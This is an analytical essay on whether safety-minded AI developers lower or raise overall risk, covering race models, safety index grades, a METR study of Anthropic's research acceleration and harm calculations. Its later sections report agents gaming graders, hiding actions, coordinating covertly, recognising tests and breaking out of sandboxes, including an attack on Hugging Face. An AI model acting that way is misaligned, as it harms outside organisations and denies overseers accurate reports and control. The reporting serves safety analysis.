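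Better tools haven't yet made Anthropic's own audits reliable. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. A company can learn this kind of lesson from its own frontier models only if it builds them, but building them also made these incidents possible.

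### When safety research makes release easier

Safety research can raise risk even when it succeeds. A business won't let an AI agent read its email if a stranger can take control of the agent by sending it a message. This attack, called prompt injection, is therefore an obstacle to sales as well as a safety problem, and so is hallucination. A developer that fixes these problems can release a model sooner and to more people, even if it has other failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

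Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method halves the chance of serious harm each time someone uses a model. If three times as many people use the model because it is safer, expected harm rises by half. This can happen even if the method doesn't make the model more capable, so the problem differs from a capabilities externality.

Anthropic saw the commercial value of safety as an advantage, arguing in 2023 that if alignment research makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in it. That value could also give developers a reason to release models earlier or more widely. Both effects are plausible, and what developers do with an improvement would help to show which is larger. Risk falls if a developer ships a safer model as planned, but may rise if it uses the improvement to justify an earlier or wider release.

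### Practices that rivals copy

Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the practices of a careful company. A nonprofit can recommend that developers test models before release, but only a developer can show that a company can run those tests and still compete. Customers, employees and regulators can then ask other companies why they don't test their models too.

Safety frameworks are the best example. In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, eight months after Anthropic published its policy, 16 companies at an international summit in Seoul promised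 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

The dates fit Anthropic's account but don't prove it. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so they were already under pressure to produce something. The early frameworks all link safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, which suggests that companies borrowed from one another or from the same advisers. Anthropic probably made the practice spread faster and influenced its form. It is much less certain that rivals would have had no frameworks without Anthropic.

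Companies can also copy a rival's safety framework more easily than its safety practices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) both made the Seoul promise, but neither had published a full framework by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute also found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

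A company that copies a rival's safeguards to stay competitive may drop them for the same reason when rivals weaken theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some made pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

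### How the companies score

The AI Safety Index offers some evidence on whether safety-oriented companies behave differently. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven independent experts reviewed this evidence, which covered 37 indicators in six areas, and graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some did not grade every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas. On the US grading scale it used, 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

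| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D |
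| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | not graded |

Anthropic did best overall, followed by OpenAI, which also began with safety-oriented aims. Google DeepMind, a division of a large technology company, was close behind OpenAI. Anthropic's lead was clearest in governance, where it got a B and Google DeepMind a C−. Its lead was small in existential safety, where it and OpenAI both got a D+. No company did better in that category, but a D+ is a poor result for a company whose founders justified building frontier models by the need to prevent a catastrophe.

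The grades partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it relied mostly on what companies disclose and couldn't verify their claims. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering it was one of the indicators. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index is useful for comparing practices that outsiders can see, but it doesn't measure a company's effect on total risk.

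Some rivals have been catching up with Anthropic since the first edition in November 2024. Anthropic got a C in that edition and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached a C, and Meta has risen from an F to a D+. But between winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta's grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The institute has revised its indicators over the years, so small changes in grade mean little. If there is a race to the top, it has mostly involved a few large American developers.

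Grades for existential safety barely changed. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in the winter edition, and that was still true in July 2026. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies had backed away from promises to match safety measures to capabilities and were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". David Krueger, another reviewer, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomed company leaders' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown. Both were judging the whole industry, including the companies that scored best.

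### Governments, customers and staff

A frontier developer can give governments evidence that others can't. Anthropic said in 2023 that if AI safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, its role would be to demonstrate this and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Something like a small version of this happened in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute reports that the existing capabilities of such systems alarmed leaders in government and finance. A working model is more persuasive than a forecast, but a company that raises the alarm this way has already created some of the danger it is warning about.

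Attention from governments doesn't guarantee influence over them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike during the American campaign against Iran, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used its system.

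People can also influence governments without training frontier models. Krueger, for example, was a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute and initiated a widely known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A frontier company's extra influence comes from what it can demonstrate and from its economic importance, which also gives it interests of its own.

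The same problem affects the argument about money and talent. A careful company deprives careless ones of revenue and engineers only to the extent that those customers and engineers would otherwise have gone to them. If a careful company earned $10 billion, with $6 billion that would otherwise have gone to laxer rivals and $4 billion from new customers, the industry as a whole would have $4 billion more to spend. If the company spent most of its revenue on larger models, the net effect could be to speed up AI progress. Anthropic's growth shows that a safety-oriented company can attract customers, but not where those customers would otherwise have gone.

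Staff may also come from places where they would have done safety work anyway. A researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic may do better work there, but may also spend half the week making a product more useful. An engineer who joins from a laxer developer, by contrast, strengthens Anthropic relative to that developer.

In his notes *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive, partly because it doesn't discuss the strong incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees would face. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work. Nanda's interest in the Jacobian lens partly answers that question. Anthropic did say that its concerns about acceleration shaped its governance, hiring and deployment, but this statement of intent doesn't explain how the company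 would resist the incentives.

### The counterfactual test

The benefit of a safety-oriented company is the difference between what its people achieve there and what they would have achieved without training frontier models. They could have worked at a nonprofit such as METR, at a university or in a government institute, using models that other companies had built. In the exposure calculation, only this difference counts towards *b*, the number of months earlier that protection arrives.

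Outsiders could have run most of the August study on automated researchers, so that part doesn't count toward the case for building at the frontier. The experiment on an unreleased Claude model and the audit of Claude's internal activity do count, because outsiders couldn't have run them. Safety frameworks are harder to classify. METR or the British government could have proposed them, but neither could have shown a rival that a commercial developer was willing to adopt one.

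A defender can reply that this comparison is too generous to outsiders. Outsiders depend on developers for access to models, and a developer that doesn't care about safety has little reason to let critics examine its newest model, let alone an unfinished one. They also have less money for computing power. If every safety-minded researcher had stayed out of the frontier companies, some of the work that looks possible from outside might have lacked funding or a suitable model to study.

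A critic can answer that developers could give qualified researchers access to unreleased models, either voluntarily or because a law required it. That would provide much of the research benefit without adding another competitor at the frontier. No law gave researchers this access in 2021, when Anthropic's founders made their choice, so the objection is stronger against continuing the strategy permanently than against the original decision.

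Companies could make the comparison easier by recording, for each major safety result, which parts required their own frontier model and how long outsiders took to reproduce the rest. A method that outsiders reproduce on open weights within weeks depends less on frontier access than one that nobody can test for years. The record would omit discoveries that outsiders might have made first if different companies had existed. But it would give defenders better evidence than a count of a company's published papers, and critics would have to say which of the results they could have done without.

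## How a cautious company can speed up the race

An AI company affects total risk through its effect on rivals as well as through its own models. When a new company reaches the frontier, the others have one more competitor, and they may cut back on precautions to stay ahead of it. This can happen even if the new company is more careful than any of them.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

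*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the effect. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

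Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − Δ to finish first, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

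*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more cautious, it would lose the race.

With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because it gives the runner-up a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5.

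Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point in small steps. Suppose two teams both start with complete safety. The runner-up cuts its safety to 0.79 and moves ahead. The leader cuts its own to 0.98 and is back in front, so the runner-up cuts a little more. This continues until the leader's safety is down to 0.4. Neither team wants a disaster or is mistaken about the risk, and both would be better off if they could agree to stop earlier.

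### Where the new company ends up

Now suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the runner-up 0.8, and a new company enters at 0.9. The new company doesn't win the race, but it halves the lead to 0.1. With *e* still at 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, *e*, but mentioned letting it differ between teams as a possible refinement. A company that cares mainly about safety might be more willing to lose, and so have a lower *e*. If the runner-up's *e* were 0.25, a lead of 0.2 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be only 20%.

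But a new company doesn't usually remove the old runner-up. If it enters at 0.9 with an *e* of 0.25, the leader has to deter both of them. The new company limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the old runner-up limits it to 0.2/0.5, also 0.4, so the chance of disaster stays at 60%. Even if the new company didn't mind losing at all, the old runner-up would still hold the leader's safety at 0.4. To get the risk down to 20%, the patient company would have to take the old runner-up's place, for instance by merging with it.

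The table shows these cases and two more in which the new company takes the lead. The existing teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and an *e* of 0.5.

| What the new company does | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.4 | 60% |
| Enters at 0.9 with *e* = 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters at 0.9 with *e* = 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Replaces the runner-up at 0.8 with *e* = 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
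| Takes the lead at 1.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Takes the lead at 1.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

A well-meaning company that leads by 0.1 is more dangerous here than the less scrupulous leader it overtook, which led by 0.2. Its good intentions don't give it more room for precautions, because a rival is close enough to overtake it if it slows down. It needs a large lead to be careful, and Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any team could reliably sustain one.

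### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered races in which teams know less. Each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If none of the *n* teams knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team's payoff also falls by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Both values are capped at 1.

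With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about capabilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind knows it must cut precautions to win, while a team that knows nothing has less to gain from cutting them. More teams also make disaster more likely in every row. The risk can instead fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5, it falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

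Frontier developers know a lot about each other because they publish benchmark scores and sell models that rivals can test. A careful company that publishes thorough evaluations informs the public but also shows its competitors how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues didn't conclude that secrecy is always better, since it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

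The model gives the chance of disaster when someone finishes, but not when they will finish, so we can't use it to estimate how many months of preparation everyone else loses when a new company joins. It also treats capabilities as fixed, whereas a real release can help rivals catch up. Adding these effects would make a new company at the frontier look worse.

The model also omits factors that favor a cautious company. In the model, safety work always slows a developer down, but a real developer gains little by skipping work that also makes its product easier to sell, such as RLHF or protection against prompt injection. Rivals in the model also can't copy a careful company's practices, so it leaves out the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for.

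The race model also has only one finish line, so a leader with perfect safeguards would end the danger. Real companies release one AI model after another, often within months of each other, and the second company to reach a dangerous capability can cause a disaster too. The leader's safeguards would end the danger only if trailing companies didn't release something worse.

The percentages therefore aren't forecasts, and the more useful result is that a company's effect on the race depends on how far it is from the others and how much everyone minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI made an offer of this kind when it promised to help a safety-conscious rival that got close to building AGI first,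 but it has since dropped that promise.

### Companies founded out of distrust

Safety-minded founders have more often split than merged. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly to keep Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, from controlling advanced AI. In 2021, several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

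Each group had reasons to distrust the people it was leaving or competing with, but each founding also added a team to the race. When senior researchers leave the leader to start a rival, they can narrow its lead both by weakening it and by creating a closer competitor. In the example with teams at 1.0 and 0.8, if a departure lowers the leader to 0.95 and the new company starts at 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.05. With *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is then 90%.

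Distrust also changes the incentives directly. If the runner-up thinks the leader's precautions are only half as effective as they really are, it will expect less from letting the leader win and will be quicker to overtake. If *k* is the share of the leader's safety that the runner-up believes in, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(1 − *k*(1 − *e*)). With a lead of 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, that is about 0.27, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 73%. The runner-up behaves as if its enmity were 0.75 instead of 0.5, though its actual enmity has not changed. The distrust may be justified, in which case the risk was already higher than the leader claimed.

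The number of companies has kept growing. The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories in two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. That averages about $800 million each, roughly a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Most are probably too small to threaten the leaders soon. When teams know each other's capabilities, a distant competitor has little effect on the leader's precautions, so the main concern is the few new laboratories that get close.

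People with much the same fears founded three competing companies in nine years. This history counts against the idea that a careful company will calm the race by joining it. It doesn't prove that the founders sped up AI, because some of them might have done similar work if they had stayed at their old employers, and large technology companies had their own reasons to invest.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

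The evidence is better on how quickly one of these companies is speeding up its own work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied, at Anthropic's invitation, how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They saw training data, computing figures and results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

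Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length the findings METR published on 5 November. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

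METR's overall judgement was similar but more cautious. It thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

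According to Infobae, METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this guess very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Employees told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, not contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no serious bottleneck that would hold back progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

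Some of the evidence was weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier used Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him.

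Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability had accelerated across the field around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. It gave the same warning about tasks that are hard to check. METR's comparison period ran until October 2025 and already included the first year of that acceleration, so reasoning models alone are unlikely to explain the doubling.

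The study measured Anthropic's speed, but not its effect on rivals or whether Anthropic was pulling away from them. That makes a large difference to how much time there is for rules and precautions. Suppose a company is ahead by what used to be six months of progress. If its rivals double their pace as well, they can cover that distance in three months, and a government that needs six months to write a rule would finish three months after they had done so. If only the careful company doubles its pace, its lead grows, and it has more time for precautions if it chooses to take them.

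### What holding a model back can still do

METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

A company that holds a model back, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude, still avoids showing rivals what is possible, but it can use the model to speed up its own research. This weakens an old argument for restraint. Holding the model back might even widen the company's lead, since competitors couldn't use it for their own research.

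Anthropic's public reports also gave outsiders an incomplete picture. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. This is close to METR's central figures. If AI use accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, it would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. But METR also saw a private version of the August report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR (2026) had also reviewed the February edition and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed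 up research before fully automating it.

METR's own study leaves the public with a similar problem. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say that redacted material had influenced them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

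Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

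McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, because rivals gain far more from knowing how Anthropic doubled its pace than from knowing that it did. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study, wants Congress to demand the full version. If lawmakers could read it in confidence, they would see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

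The argument also bears on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. If Anthropic's methods would help its rivals go faster, the rivals don't yet know everything Anthropic knows. They may discover it within months, but until then Anthropic's research is making some capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would. If the methods leak, the research will have sped up the rivals too.

### Can one company slow down alone?

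Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, made the same accusation against Anthropic as against OpenAI, despite Anthropic's better safety record. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, had already said when he announced his departure that even a laboratory that truly wants to be responsible has to worry about rivals cutting corners to catch up, and that this pushes all of them to speed up. The race model describes the same threat from the runner-up, which applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

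Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded a good part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026, while METR was still working at the company. He urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
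2. The industry would coordinate on the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman also supported it and spoke of evaluators having access like that of employees. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, backed the wider call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it.

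The timing of Amodei's essay doesn't prove hypocrisy, though a critic could say that he asked everyone to slow down while his own company was moving twice as fast as before. Most of the acceleration METR measured came before the essay, and Amodei was proposing a joint slowdown. But Anthropic finished training another model in September or October, so the company didn't halt immediately after the essay.

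The race model helps explain why he might have wanted company. If a leader at 1.0 and a single rival at 0.8 compete with *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader instead commits to complete safety and the rival believes it, the rival can win with a safety of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The leader loses the race but lowers the risk, because its rival can win without cutting safety as much.

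This changes if a third team is close behind, with a capability of, say, 0.7. When the leader drops back, the other two compete with a gap of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Whether the leader's restraint helps therefore depends mainly on how closely matched the companies behind it are. With so many companies now at or near the frontier, the three-team case looks more realistic. Even with only two teams, the leader would be tempted to break its promise, because it could win by giving up very little safety. Developers' retreat from their pledges to pause suggests that such temptations are real.

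A defender of a unilateral slowdown can reply that rivals learn from the leader's releases and published research. If they depend on these, they will slow down to some extent when the leader does, which the model doesn't allow for. This reply was probably stronger in 2022 than it is now. OpenAI is also using AI to advance its research and wants to build an automated researcher by March 2028, so it has its own way to keep up its pace. Still, a company that slows down on its own stops adding to the pressure, and can show that slowing down doesn't have to put it out of business.

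A joint slowdown would be more effective, but each company would need to know that the others were keeping to it. Outside evaluators could help with this, so Amodei's first step has some value for the second. METR has shown that developers will let outsiders in for limited purposes. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a similar test at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but they were short and narrow. METR's longer study of Anthropic was also separate from the new commitment, and McCandlish said it had begun well before the pledge.

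Measuring a company's pace is harder than finding holes in its monitoring. After 11 weeks of unusual access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic had probably sped up to between 1.3 and 3 times its old rate. An evaluator with that much uncertainty couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down by 20%. Computing power is easier to count, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, so limiting that growth alone wouldn't have prevented it. A workable agreement would probably also have to cover how much computing power companies give to experiments and to the AI agents that help with research. Evaluators would need permission to tell the other companies when one broke the agreement.

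## What the developer's intentions change in a trained model, and what they do not

Even if a careful company speeds up its rivals, its own models could be less dangerous than theirs. That depends on how far training gives the models the traits the company intended. Developers write down what they want, turn it into training tasks and rewards, and test the result. At each stage, the model can end up different from what they intended.

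### From an aim to a model's behaviour

A developer often starts with a written statement of how the model should behave, such as *Claude's Constitution*. Its writers can only cover the situations they think of. Instructions for a single task have the same limit, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. Its staff asked AI agents to break into a simulated network and gave them internet access to download tools. OpenAI, which had models in the test, wrote that AISI had specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet. Some of the agents then targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

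A developer's training tasks can also differ from what it intended. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. Instead of reporting that it couldn't get the files, the agent tried to break into an internal server to get online. OpenAI described this in a technical report published after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but said that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a proper solution.

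A grading program then rewards the model's results, and it can reward only what it measures. In another OpenAI task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, got access to the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made similar cheating more likely.

Even a sound reward can teach a model something broader than the developer intended. OpenAI trained its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. When the tool was switched off, some agents left notes for each other in shared systems, which OpenAI thinks was a generalisation from that training. It later reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and found that improper communication hadn't become much more common overall during one training run, but serious cases had risen sharply.

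Tests before release may miss such problems because models increasingly learn to recognise tests, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, explained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale cases of an agent successfully disguising what it was doing. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on.

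A careful developer can address each of these problems by checking that tasks have solutions, looking for cheating before rewarding it, and reading chains of thought during training. OpenAI discovered much of the cheating only when it looked back after the attack. It had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A developer can make these mistakes without bad intentions, so good intentions help only if they lead people to do these checks and act on what they find.

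### Two ways to count the harm

Once a model is in use, the expected harm from misuse is

attempts × chance of decisive help × chance that safeguards fail × damage.

Help is decisive if the attempt would succeed with the model and fail without it. The expected harm from the model's own conduct is

runs × rate of unauthorised action × damage,

where a run is one task that the model works on from start to finish. A developer's intentions affect some of these factors much more than others.

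| Factor | What mainly determines it | What a careful developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | Number of users and their aims | Vet users and close accounts |
| Chance of decisive help | Capability | Leave some dangerous knowledge out of training |
| Chance that safeguards fail | Quality of the safeguards and skill of the attackers | Build and test better safeguards |
| Damage from misuse | Capability and society's defences | Little on its own |
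| Runs | Demand | Limit access and give up revenue |
| Rate of unauthorised action | Training, instructions and type of task | Improve training, instructions and monitoring |
| Damage from an unauthorised action | Capability and what the model can reach | Restrict the model's access to networks and accounts |

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to misuse a model. The model could give decisive help in 1% of them, its safeguards fail in 5% of those cases, and each failure leads to $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million. The next model could give decisive help in 4% of attempts, but its safeguards fail in only 2% of those cases. The expected harm rises to $8 million, even though the developer has cut the safeguards' failure rate by more than half.

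Developers need to measure the safeguards' failure rate on the attempts that could do the most harm. If most people who try to misuse a model are amateurs, the safeguards might stop 98% of all attempts but only 70% of those by skilled attackers, who may also be the people best able to use the model's help. A developer would then underestimate the harm if it multiplied the average failure rate by the average harm that attempts would cause without safeguards.

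Wider use can cancel out a safety improvement, and it can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer's model causes 2 incidents per million runs and people run it a million times. A more careful developer's model causes 1 incident per million runs, but people run it 3 million times. A newspaper that counted incidents would rank the careful developer worse, with 3 incidents against 2, even though each of that developer's customers is safer.

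Whether the careful company has raised the total number of incidents depends on where its 3 million runs came from. If all of them would otherwise have gone to the laxer model, there would have been 8 incidents without the careful company, rather than 5. If the careful company created all 3 million by attracting new users, there would have been only 2 incidents without it. The careful company therefore lowers the total only if more than half of its runs would otherwise have gone to its rival. In general, that share has to exceed the careful model's incident rate divided by the laxer model's, so a company that is only slightly safer has to take nearly all its business from rivals to lower the total.

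A model's rate also varies with the task. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A developer could therefore report a low rate from short, easy tasks and see a much higher one when customers give the model long, difficult work.

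The second formula treats the damage from each run separately, but agents can learn from each other. If one agent finds a way out and tells a thousand others, its discovery changes what all of them can do. The average number of incidents may then poorly predict how bad the worst one could be.

### When the models reached outside systems

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws when the Hugging Face attack began. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. From 8 July 2026, some of them got around both restrictions. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed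 suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

According to METR, agents with impossible tasks were trying to fool the program that scored them. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understood that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a good score, and many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

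METR's figures are independent but imperfect. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR said that no redactions other than those it noted affected its conclusions in an important way.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

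The three Claude models involved behaved differently:

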